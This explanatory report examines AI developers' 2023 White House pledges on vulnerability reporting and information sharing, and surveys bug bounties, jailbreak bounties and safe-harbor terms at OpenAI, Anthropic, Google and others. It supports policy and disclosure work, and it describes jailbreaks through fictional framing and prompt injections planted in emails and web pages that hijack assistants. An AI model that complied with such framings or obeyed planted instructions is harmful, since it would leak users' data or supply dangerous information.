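# Third-party vulnerability reporting and information-sharing pledges by AI developers

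## What did the companies promise, and what would count as keeping the promise?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen technology companies made eight voluntary promises to the US government about artificial intelligence. These 2023 White House commitments range from testing models before release to labeling AI-generated images. Two of the eight depend on people outside the company. The fourth, the vulnerability-reporting pledge, is a promise to give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws in the company's AI systems. The second, the information-sharing pledge, is a promise to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies.

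Both pledges address the limits of red-teaming, in which developers attack their own models before release. A team of testers cannot try everything that millions of users will, so somebody outside the company will find what the testers missed. Companies have reason to share these findings because a trick that defeats one company's model may well defeat a competitor's.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the voluntary commitments, on 21 July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024 (White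 House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The government set up no body to monitor any of this. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, pointed out on the first day that some of the commitments call for outside oversight but don't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The text contains no deadline or penalty. Outsiders therefore have to work out for themselves whether a company has kept its word, and they need to start with the exact wording.

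### Flaws, bounties and safe harbors

A security hole is a defect in the software around a model, such as a bug in a chatbot's website that lets one customer open another customer's saved conversations. An engineer can find the faulty code and repair it. A model flaw is a weakness in how the model itself behaves, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent if the request takes a certain form. There may be no faulty line of code to repair. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons why software security practices do not fully apply to model flaws. Developers may not know how to fix a flaw after somebody has found it, and they may struggle to define in advance what counts as one.

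A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. For example, a user might ask for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice, and get a recipe that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. A jailbreak is universal if the same framing works for many different harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the text makes the system act against its own user. For example, an assistant that manages somebody's email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, and follow it.

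A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within its stated scope. An online shop might offer $500 for a hole in its checkout page and nothing for one in its blog. A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws. It need not pay, and can be as simple as an email address on the company's website with a page explaining what to send there. In 2023, the UK government doubted that bounties could simply be transferred from software to AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes a later blog post in which the country's cyber security and AI security agencies broadly welcomed new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic for finding ways around the companies' safeguards.

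People who find flaws usually want to publish them eventually. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the affected vendors first and publish after an agreed period for fixing the flaw. A researcher who discovers that one hidden sentence fools three companies' assistants would write to all three, wait perhaps ninety days, and then post the finding. The planned publication gives the companies a reason to fix the flaw quickly. It is less clear what to do when no fix is in sight, and the UK government accepted that publishing a flaw nobody can fix may not be justified.

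A researcher who sends a chatbot a thousand questions about explosives, to count how many get past the filter, looks a lot like someone who wants to build a bomb and is probably breaking the terms of service. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account. With only a legal safe harbor, the researcher could still lose access halfway through the count.

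### The vulnerability-reporting pledge

The fourth commitment has the same wording in the White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and its September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The signatories recognize that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming. For systems "within scope", they commit either to reward outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses (the text's example is "unsafe behaviors") through "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", or to extend the bug bounties they already run to cover AI.

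The "or" matters because the two routes require different things. A company that takes the first is plainly inviting reports of model flaws, since unsafe behavior is the only example in the sentence. A company that takes the second only has to bring AI systems into a program it already runs, and most such programs were developed to deal with security holes. If it added its chatbot's website and login system to the bounty but excluded jailbreaks, it would have a respectable case that it had kept the pledge on a literal reading. A stricter reader would answer that the whole sentence is about disclosing weaknesses such as unsafe behaviors, and that the commitment's heading covers "issues and vulnerabilities", which looks wider than security holes. The stricter reading fits the purpose better, but nobody has the authority to rule out the looser one.

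Either route requires an incentive. A company with an unpaid disclosure program therefore falls short of the text unless it also runs a contest or offers a prize, even if its staff answer every report of a jailbreak within a day. Yet a company whose bounty pays only for website bugs arguably complies.

The pledge also leaves out most of what happens after a researcher reports a flaw. It sets no minimum payment, so one small contest would seem to satisfy it. It does not require companies to reply, repair the flaw, let the researcher publish, or offer either kind of safe harbor. The White House described a stronger commitment in its summary for the press, with "a robust reporting mechanism" through which people find flaws and companies fix them quickly.

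### The information-sharing pledge

In the broad heading of the second commitment, the companies promise to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear in a model without anyone having planned them.

The paragraph under the heading is narrower. What the companies firmly undertake is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices. The text gives as an example of such standards the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The exchange of information comes one sentence later, with a weaker verb: the forum "can facilitate the sharing of information" about new capabilities and emerging threats. "Can" expresses a possibility. A company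 could join a standards group, attend every meeting, never pass on a single jailbreak, and still have done what it firmly undertook to do. (Several of the signatories did found such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023.)

The companies use a slightly stronger verb for governments, saying they "will engage closely" with them, and with civil society and academia. But they promise this only "as appropriate", and the companies judge what is appropriate.

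The White House text that eight companies signed in September adds another qualification, that the forum can facilitate sharing "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The July text has no such phrase in this commitment. The reference to laws changes little, because the companies had to obey the law anyway. The reference to contracts matters more, because a company chooses which contracts to sign. If it has promised a customer or supplier to keep a failure confidential, it can now cite that promise as a reason not to share information about the failure.

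The White House's press summary again went further than the pledge. Its July and September fact sheets both said that the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". Anyone who read only the fact sheets would expect the companies to actually share information.

### Which models, and for how long

Both texts open with a scope clause. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models above a certain level of capability, which differs between the two documents. The July text set that level at the "current industry frontier", which it listed as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. On that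 reading, the promise to reward people for finding flaws covered none of the chatbots in use when the companies made it.

In September the threshold for coverage changed to the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". This suited the second group of signatories, several of which were not competing for the industry lead. Under the July wording, a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could have released a series of improved models without any being covered, whereas the September wording covers any new model that surpasses the company's own best. The White House did not specify in its 2024 announcement which threshold Apple had accepted.

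The clause matters mainly for the vulnerability-reporting pledge, which is limited to "systems within scope". The information-sharing pledge mentions no particular models. By late 2026, the leading developers' flagship models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they are in scope under either wording. It is less certain whether smaller models are covered. If "current" means current at the time of signing, nearly everything a major developer now sells is in scope. If it means current at the time of each release, a cheap model that is less capable than the company's best is never in scope, however many people use it.

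The companies "intend" to stand by the commitments until there are regulations in force "covering substantially the same issues". The government saw the pledges as temporary from the start, describing them in July as a first step toward binding obligations and in September as a bridge to government action. The companies' wording does not specify whose regulations count, so a state or European law might or might not end a promise made in Washington. It is also unclear whether a law on one of the eight subjects would end all eight promises or only the one it replaces. These questions matter now because laws already cover some of the same issues.

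A newer set of voluntary promises does not trigger the clause. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four steps, including internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line from the accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, which implies that they are not yet law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, considers the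 accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Unlike the 2023 text, however, the accord gives someone the job of checking. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. But those auditors will examine internal controls, and none of the steps described in these accounts concerns rewards for outside researchers.

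### What Britain asked for in 2023

The UK government made a similar request before it hosted an AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. It encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October it issued a list of practices that a good policy might include. Two of these practices concern reports from outside the company. One, under product security, is to give security researchers ways to report vulnerabilities "and receive legal safe harbour for doing so". The other is to have clear and public processes that "function effectively" for reporting model flaws. Such a process could accept reports of jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of private data, bias and several other problems.

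The British government explicitly included a safe harbor for researchers, a protection the US government had left out, but did not insist on the reward that the US had asked for. The safe harbor appears in the passage on product security and not in the one on model flaws, so researchers who study jailbreaks cannot be sure it was meant for them. The British measures were voluntary, and the government called the document a potential menu from which each company could choose.

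### Sharing information and reporting incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, such as warning competitors about a new jailbreak, from incident reporting, such as notifying a regulator of an accident, although people often use the same words for both. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and usually happens before any harm. It relies on trust, because companies reveal less when they expect to be fined or sued for what they reveal. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set definition. The company then notifies an authority within a fixed period, usually because a law requires it, and the information flows one way.

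The information-sharing pledge does not define an incident, name an authority to notify or set a time limit, so a company that kept quiet about a serious accident would not clearly have broken it. In slides for a NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The Forum would leave near-misses and early warning signs mostly to voluntary channels, arguing that broad reporting duties bury officials in trivial reports and discourage candor. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to do the reporting. The UK government's 2023 list, by contrast, wanted developers to report near-misses to the authorities along with actual incidents. If developers share a near-miss only with each other, it may help them repair their models, but the authorities may never learn how close it came to causing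 harm.

### Three tests

Three questions are worth asking of either pledge: does a channel exist, does it cover the flaws that matter, and does it work?

The easiest test is whether a channel exists, since a bounty has a public page and a forum has a list of members. This test is also the closest to the wording of the commitments. For the vulnerability-reporting pledge, the channel must also offer some reward, because the companies promised one.

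Checking what a bounty covers takes more reading. Its published rules show whether it pays for jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons or prompt injections that make an assistant act against its user, or only for security flaws in the website. The phrase "unsafe behaviors" in the fourth commitment is a fair basis for expecting bounties to cover such jailbreaks and prompt injections. The heading of the second commitment lists the information to be shared: safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. A forum that discussed only general best practices would not cover most of that list.

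A reporting channel works if someone competent reads each report, answers the sender, and either gets the flaw fixed or explains why it can't be. An exchange between companies works if the warning arrives in time for the recipient to act on it. This standard asks for more than the signatories literally promised, so a company can fail it without breaking its commitment. It is still fair, because fixing flaws quickly was the reason the White House publicly gave for the pledge. The evidence is uneven, because anyone can send a company a test report and time the reply, but outsiders can't send a test warning from one member of the Frontier Model Forum to another.

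## Which flaws do the companies' bug bounties pay for, and which do they exclude?

As of late 2026, the big AI developers pay outsiders mostly for flaws that let an attacker harm the company or one of its customers. In a typical case, a stranger hijacks someone's AI assistant and reads their email. The companies mostly don't pay for jailbreaks, in which the customer misuses the model and any victim is someone else. The main exception is biology, where OpenAI and Anthropic offer selected researchers tens of thousands of dollars for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information.

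This pattern fits poorly with the vulnerability-reporting pledge, whose only example of a weakness is "unsafe behaviors". The pattern developed over years, and some of it predates the pledge.

### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI launched its first bounty on 11 April 2023, three months before it signed the White House commitments, so the commitments did not prompt the program. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, hosts it. A day after the launch, Fortune (2023) found 14 accepted reports on Bugcrowd, with an average payment of $1,287.50. Most payments were between $200 and $300, but one was $6,500.

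In the post launching its bug bounty, OpenAI asked for reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". The program's 2024 rules excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations (where a model makes something up), "getting the model to tell you how to do bad things" and getting it to write malicious code. OpenAI's reason was that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". People could report them through a feedback form, without pay. OpenAI made an exception for output that also had a directly verifiable effect on the security of one of its services. For instance, a prompt that made ChatGPT reveal another customer's saved chats could qualify for a reward.

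Even with these exclusions, the bounty arguably satisfies the pledge on a literal reading, since it already covered ChatGPT when OpenAI signed.

OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes a further increase that November. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses for well-documented reports and repeat contributors. Few researchers receive that much. In late March 2026 DIGIT found that OpenAI had rewarded 417 security reports in all, about a dozen a month, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95. The November increase should raise that average, since the midpoints of the payment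 ranges for medium and more serious flaws more than quadrupled.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Almost three years after its first program, OpenAI (2026) announced a second on 25 March, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that are dangerous but are not security holes. It deals mainly with agents, which are AI products that act on the user's behalf, for example by browsing websites, filling in forms or running code.

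Researchers can claim a reward from OpenAI for reporting a third-party prompt injection that works reliably. For example, hidden text on a hotel's page might instruct an agent comparing prices to send the user's personal details to a stranger. OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or any other harmful action, provided the harm is plausible and material. The products in scope include the Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

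The other listed categories protect OpenAI itself. One covers leaks of the company's proprietary information, so the program does pay for bad output when it reveals such information, including how the models reason. Another covers ways around account controls, such as evading a ban.

In its announcement, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks as such from its bug bounty program and directs people who find dangerous ones to its private biology campaigns. It also excludes general breaches of its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples of what it won't pay for are mild, namely rude language and information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. A jailbreak with a serious effect might still qualify, because OpenAI says it will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to "user harm" and have a specific remedy. But a researcher who submits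 a jailbreak that produces working malware can't be sure of being paid.

A report of agent hijacking also qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. Some threshold is sensible, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, and an engineer who cannot reproduce an attack will struggle to fix it or to tell whether a fix has worked. But half is high for this kind of flaw. If a thousand agents read a popular page and its hidden text hijacks only one in ten, the attacker still has a hundred victims.

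*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection, but its example is a terrorist group that needs a jailbreak to work only once, and the program excludes jailbreaks. The post also quotes a more lenient passage from the program's detailed rules, under which OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher must show that the result was not a fluke. OpenAI may therefore be more flexible in practice than its announcement suggests.

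The top payment for a safety report was $7,500 at launch, a small fraction of the top security payment. To earn the full $7,500, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and include clear recommendations for dealing with it. The November increase that Pogorelec describes was for security bounties.

Few results have been published. DIGIT counted two rewarded reports in the first few days, averaging $500. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the total had reached six by mid-2026, and the recent average was $250, the minimum payment. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already robust, but adds that few researchers may know about the program, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a list of rejected reports. The low maximum reward could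 also be a reason, since a skilled researcher who can find both kinds of flaw has a strong financial incentive to look for security holes instead.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI does pay for biology jailbreaks, but researchers must apply and sign an NDA. The first round, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened on 17 July 2025 and covered only ChatGPT agent. The task was to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. In the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which began testing that September, the first person to clear all ten questions with one prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. The larger prize for a single prompt makes sense because anyone can reuse a prompt that works for everything, while a collection of separate tricks takes more skill to apply.

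OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five questions about biology and confined it to one product, the desktop version of Codex. These contests were all temporary, and a researcher who found a universal jailbreak between rounds, or in a product the contest didn't cover, could not earn a reward. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a continuing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. This fixed the timing problem, but the program still covers only biology.

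### Anthropic

Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks earlier, in August 2024. It gave invited researchers access to unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. This program came after the pledge and fits its wording unusually well because it offers a bounty for finding unsafe behavior.

The second round, in May 2025, tested an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that filters what Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, may discuss based on a list of principles. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. The round ended on 18 May, and within days the participants moved to a new program on the newly released Claude Opus 4.

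Anthropic's continuing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted participants get free access to a version of the latest model with its filters in place, along with a set of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic scores the answers they extract for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale. Like OpenAI, it requires an NDA. Participants may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed, so the public can learn how many people have beaten the filters only if the company agrees.

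The bounties covered fewer subjects as the rewards rose. The $15,000 program covered CBRN and cybersecurity, the $25,000 round covered CBRN, and the $35,000 program covers biological threats. OpenAI also dropped the chemistry questions from its contests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes both companies' bounties as CBRN programs, but the companies' current terms name only biology. Someone who found a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent could not be sure that either company would pay.

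Anthropic partly filled the cybersecurity gap in July 2026, after its model Claude Fable 5 returned from a government-imposed suspension. The company opened a channel on HackerOne, another bounty platform, for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can report there without an NDA and may also tell other affected companies. But the channel doesn't pay, so it would not satisfy the pledge on its own.

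People outside the bounty can also report universal jailbreaks, including those for biology, through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, with no stated reward. Conventional security holes go to a separate bug bounty, which Anthropic has merged with its older disclosure program.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI

Google, Microsoft and Meta were paying for reports of security holes long before 2023 and have since extended their programs to AI. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that Google and Microsoft were the first companies to state that they would accept reports of model extraction, in which an attacker steals a model or reconstructs it from its answers. The study dates this only to 2023, so it could have come before or after the pledge.

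Google pays for many kinds of flaws in its AI products. These include prompt injections that make an AI system take harmful actions, such as a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do something they never asked for. Google also pays for flaws where an AI system leaks a user's private information or helps a convincing phishing attack get past Google's warnings, and for attacks that steal a complete model. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* puts the top payment at $20,000, for the most serious kind of flaw in one of Google's most important AI products. Google excludes hallucinations and prompts that merely produce forbidden content.

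Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws and accepts some that have no close equivalent in ordinary software, such as an input that reliably produces a "highly unexpected output". It has revised its AI terms more often than any other company in the study by Piao and colleagues, mostly to change how it assesses reports and what it pays for them. Meta also accepts AI reports but, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, excludes jailbreaks and problems with a model's content. One reason it gives for rejecting reports is that testers can't consistently reproduce the result. Amazon's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, treats some harmful output and hallucinations as questions of "responsible AI usage" with "no clear application security impact".

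Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, never signed the 2023 commitments but has a bug bounty. The bounty excludes "model issues", which researchers are supposed to email to a safety address. Its formal position on jailbreaks is therefore much the same as that of Google and Meta, which did sign. This comparison shows no sign that the pledge influenced this part of the rules, though one comparison can't settle what the pledge achieved.

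| Program | Start | Who may enter | In scope | Excluded | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | April 2023, before the pledge | Public | Security holes in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | Jailbreaks and hallucinations without a security impact | $100,000; $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | July 2025; continuous since July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Jailbreaks on other subjects | $50,000 |
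| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Public | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | $7,500 at launch |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | August 2024; continuous since May 2025 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Narrow jailbreaks, security holes | $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel | July 2026 | Public | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Jailbreaks on other subjects | None |
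| Google | Model theft in scope since 2023 | Public | Hijacked AI products, data leaks, model theft | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | $20,000 |
| Microsoft | Model theft in scope since 2023 | Public | Model theft, manipulated inputs | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Meta | AI terms by 2025 | Public | AI flaws with a security impact | Jailbreaks, model content | Not confirmed |
| Amazon | AI terms by 2025 | Public | AI flaws with a security impact | Harmful output without a security impact | Not confirmed |
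| SpaceXAI (not a signatory) | Not confirmed | Public | Conventional security holes | All model issues | Not confirmed |

### Do jailbreaks belong in a bounty?

Google argues against paying for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing harmful content "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A bounty works well for a bug that an engineer can fix quickly, but if a company has to retrain a model to change its behavior, paying for more examples of a known weakness achieves very little. Google has also said that eliminating jailbreaks entirely may be infeasible, and its policy describes abuse risks as inherent to a product's features.

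Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave dispute the premise, arguing that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. If they are right, a developer can use a report of one prompt to stop variants that nobody has tried yet, which makes the report far more valuable. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of them, so both have experience with the current reporting channels and an interest in better ones.

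Who is right probably depends on where a company puts its safeguards. Anthropic's bounty pays for jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges. A company can update a classifier without changing the model. If it relies instead on training the model to refuse, a fix is slower and may make the model worse at something else. Google's description could be accurate for trained refusals but too pessimistic for classifiers.

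Research by one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. A company that paid $35,000 for each could spend millions and still have more to find, which supports Google's position. But the same techniques evidently did not produce that many in the other two models, which supports the critics because it suggests that better safeguards make a real difference.

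Google also argues that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Security teams have long used this reasoning to dismiss tricks that affect only the person who plays them, such as altering a shop's webpage in your own browser so that everything looks free. The reasoning fails for the worst jailbreaks, because a model that gives someone a workable method for making a pathogen endangers people outside the session.

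Piao and colleagues set out a more general version of the security teams' view. A spell-checker will correct the grammar of an abusive letter, and nobody could report this as a bug. On this view, chatbots have changed what people expect software to prevent, but not what a vulnerability is. The comparison is fair for rude language, but it is weaker when a company has built a safeguard to stop a certain kind of output, has told the public about it, and then learns that it doesn't work.

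Companies would also need staff to read all the reports. People can produce jailbreaks without any programming skill, and AI can now write plausible bug reports in bulk. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google froze its bounty for open-source software in October 2026 after a flood of poorly researched AI-written submissions. That bounty was separate from Google's AI program, but an open invitation to send in jailbreaks could well attract a similar flood. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of this problem by screening applicants and giving them a fixed set of questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. However, screening also keeps out unknown people who happen to have found something serious.

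Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's earlier warning that someone with a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it.

Google's objections are persuasive against a bounty for every jailbreak, but much less so against a bounty for universal jailbreaks in a few areas where the harm could be enormous, since two of its competitors already run one. OpenAI said in 2024 that model safety issues did not fit well within a bounty, but a year later it was offering $25,000 for one kind of safety issue.

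### The wider industry

Outside the handful of leading developers, most AI companies don't run a paid bounty. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, compiled in nine categories of AI. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the major bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies. The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no visible channel for reporting a flaw of any kind, not even an email address. About 40% of the 264 companies ran a paid bounty.

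The researchers then searched the policies for mentions of AI and found them at 48 companies. They split these passages into 422 short units and classified each by what the company was saying. Two of them independently classified a sample of 100 units and agreed closely. They also checked archived versions of the policies to see what had changed and when.

They sorted the companies into three groups:

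- **Proactive** companies (46, which the paper gives as 16% although it works out at 17%) say which AI flaws they accept, or at least where to send them. Only nine of these give AI reports strong support, with things like detailed definitions, testing guides or a separate channel. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic are among the nine.
- **Silent** companies (115, or 44%) accept vulnerability reports but do not mention AI in their policies. Some may still fix AI flaws: the coding tool Cursor has repaired a prompt injection although its policy never mentions the subject.
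- **Restrictive** companies (103, or 39%) give researchers nowhere to go. The label is a little misleading, because 96 of them are simply the companies without any channel. Just seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

Among companies that build the underlying models, the picture is better. Nearly half mention AI flaws or products, and only 8% have no channel.

The policies that discuss AI tend to accept and exclude the same flaws as OpenAI's and Google's. Companies accept model extraction in nine of the ten policies that mention it, prompt injection in ten of 14, jailbreaks in three of 11, and hallucinations in one of seven. They are most evenly split on harmful or insecure output, which ten accept and 12 do not. These numbers are small and come from the minority of companies that address AI at all, but the order is plausible, because companies are readiest to pay when their own property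 or their customers' data is at risk.

Piao and colleagues also found that disclosure policies lagged behind research and events. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, seven years before Google and Microsoft said they would accept reports of such attacks. 70% of the AI mentions in disclosure policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 46% of the academic papers and 45% of the publicly reported incidents. But Asana, which makes project-management software, said in 2020 that it would consider reports of prompt injection, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

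The policies differ from the incidents in subject as well as timing. The researchers matched about 320 entries in a public database of AI incidents to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, and misinformation another 15%, while the policies concentrate on technical attacks. The comparison is rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because the database depends heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a data theft. A bounty may also be the wrong tool for many of these incidents, because users can notice a chatbot's insults without being paid to look for them.

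The archived policies offer a little evidence about the pledge's effect. Seven companies changed their AI terms in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Three of the nine strongest supporters say they follow frameworks such as the White House commitments or a similar international code. But companies were quickly adding AI to their products after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so many would have had to rewrite their policies anyway.

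## Are outside researchers protected, and may they publish what they find?

AI companies often promise in writing not to sue people who look for security holes in their products, but these promises often don't cover people who look for model flaws. Promises not to close a researcher's account are rarer still. Researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology bounty get permission to test but give up much of their freedom to publish.

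The vulnerability-reporting pledge requires neither kind of safe harbor, but a reward is a weak incentive for researchers who expect to lose their accounts while trying to earn it.

### Why testing a model can break its terms

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not get its models to produce, including a lot of legal content. Testing a model's safeguards means asking for that content, which breaks the policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that this also breaks the terms of service, the contract between the company and the user, so the company may close the account or sue.

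A company can easily close a researcher's account, and doing so can cause the researcher a lot of damage. Unlike search engines, the best-known AI models require an account, and a researcher may need the same one for several other studies. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most people. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what prompted them.

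The case the paper describes is that of the artist Reid Southen, one of its co-authors, who reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, so returning was awkward and soon cost hundreds of dollars. Midjourney never signed the 2023 White House commitments. Its terms also warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

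Besides a contract claim, researchers may face claims under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or goes beyond what it authorized. If the terms forbid jailbreaks, a company could argue that anyone who writes one has exceeded their authorization, though how the law applies to attacks on AI models is unsettled. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a company could claim that its safeguards are such locks. Some violations of either law are crimes.

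Longpre and colleagues argue that these risks are real. Security researchers have faced claims under the computer-access law, and when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI responded that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But in neither example did an AI developer sue someone for testing a model's safety, so the risk of a ban is better documented than the risk of such a lawsuit.

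A company's promise not to sue does not protect researchers from criminal charges. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Getting a chatbot to produce racist abuse may not fit that definition. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

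### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Cohere and Midjourney in March 2024. All but Midjourney had signed the White House commitments. For each developer's main model, the researchers recorded what access outsiders could get and whether the company had a bug bounty or a legal safe harbor. They also checked whether the company described its enforcement process, gave reasons for its enforcement decisions and heard appeals.

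Six of the seven companies prohibited much of this research in their terms. The seventh, Cohere, allowed "adversarial attacks" by people who disclosed flaws appropriately, according to the researchers' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. Even Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

The safe harbors that existed mostly protected people looking for conventional security flaws. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding could judge the person who made it. OpenAI went furthest, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though it remained unclear exactly which activities these terms covered.

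Researchers who lost an account often had little recourse. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible appeals process.

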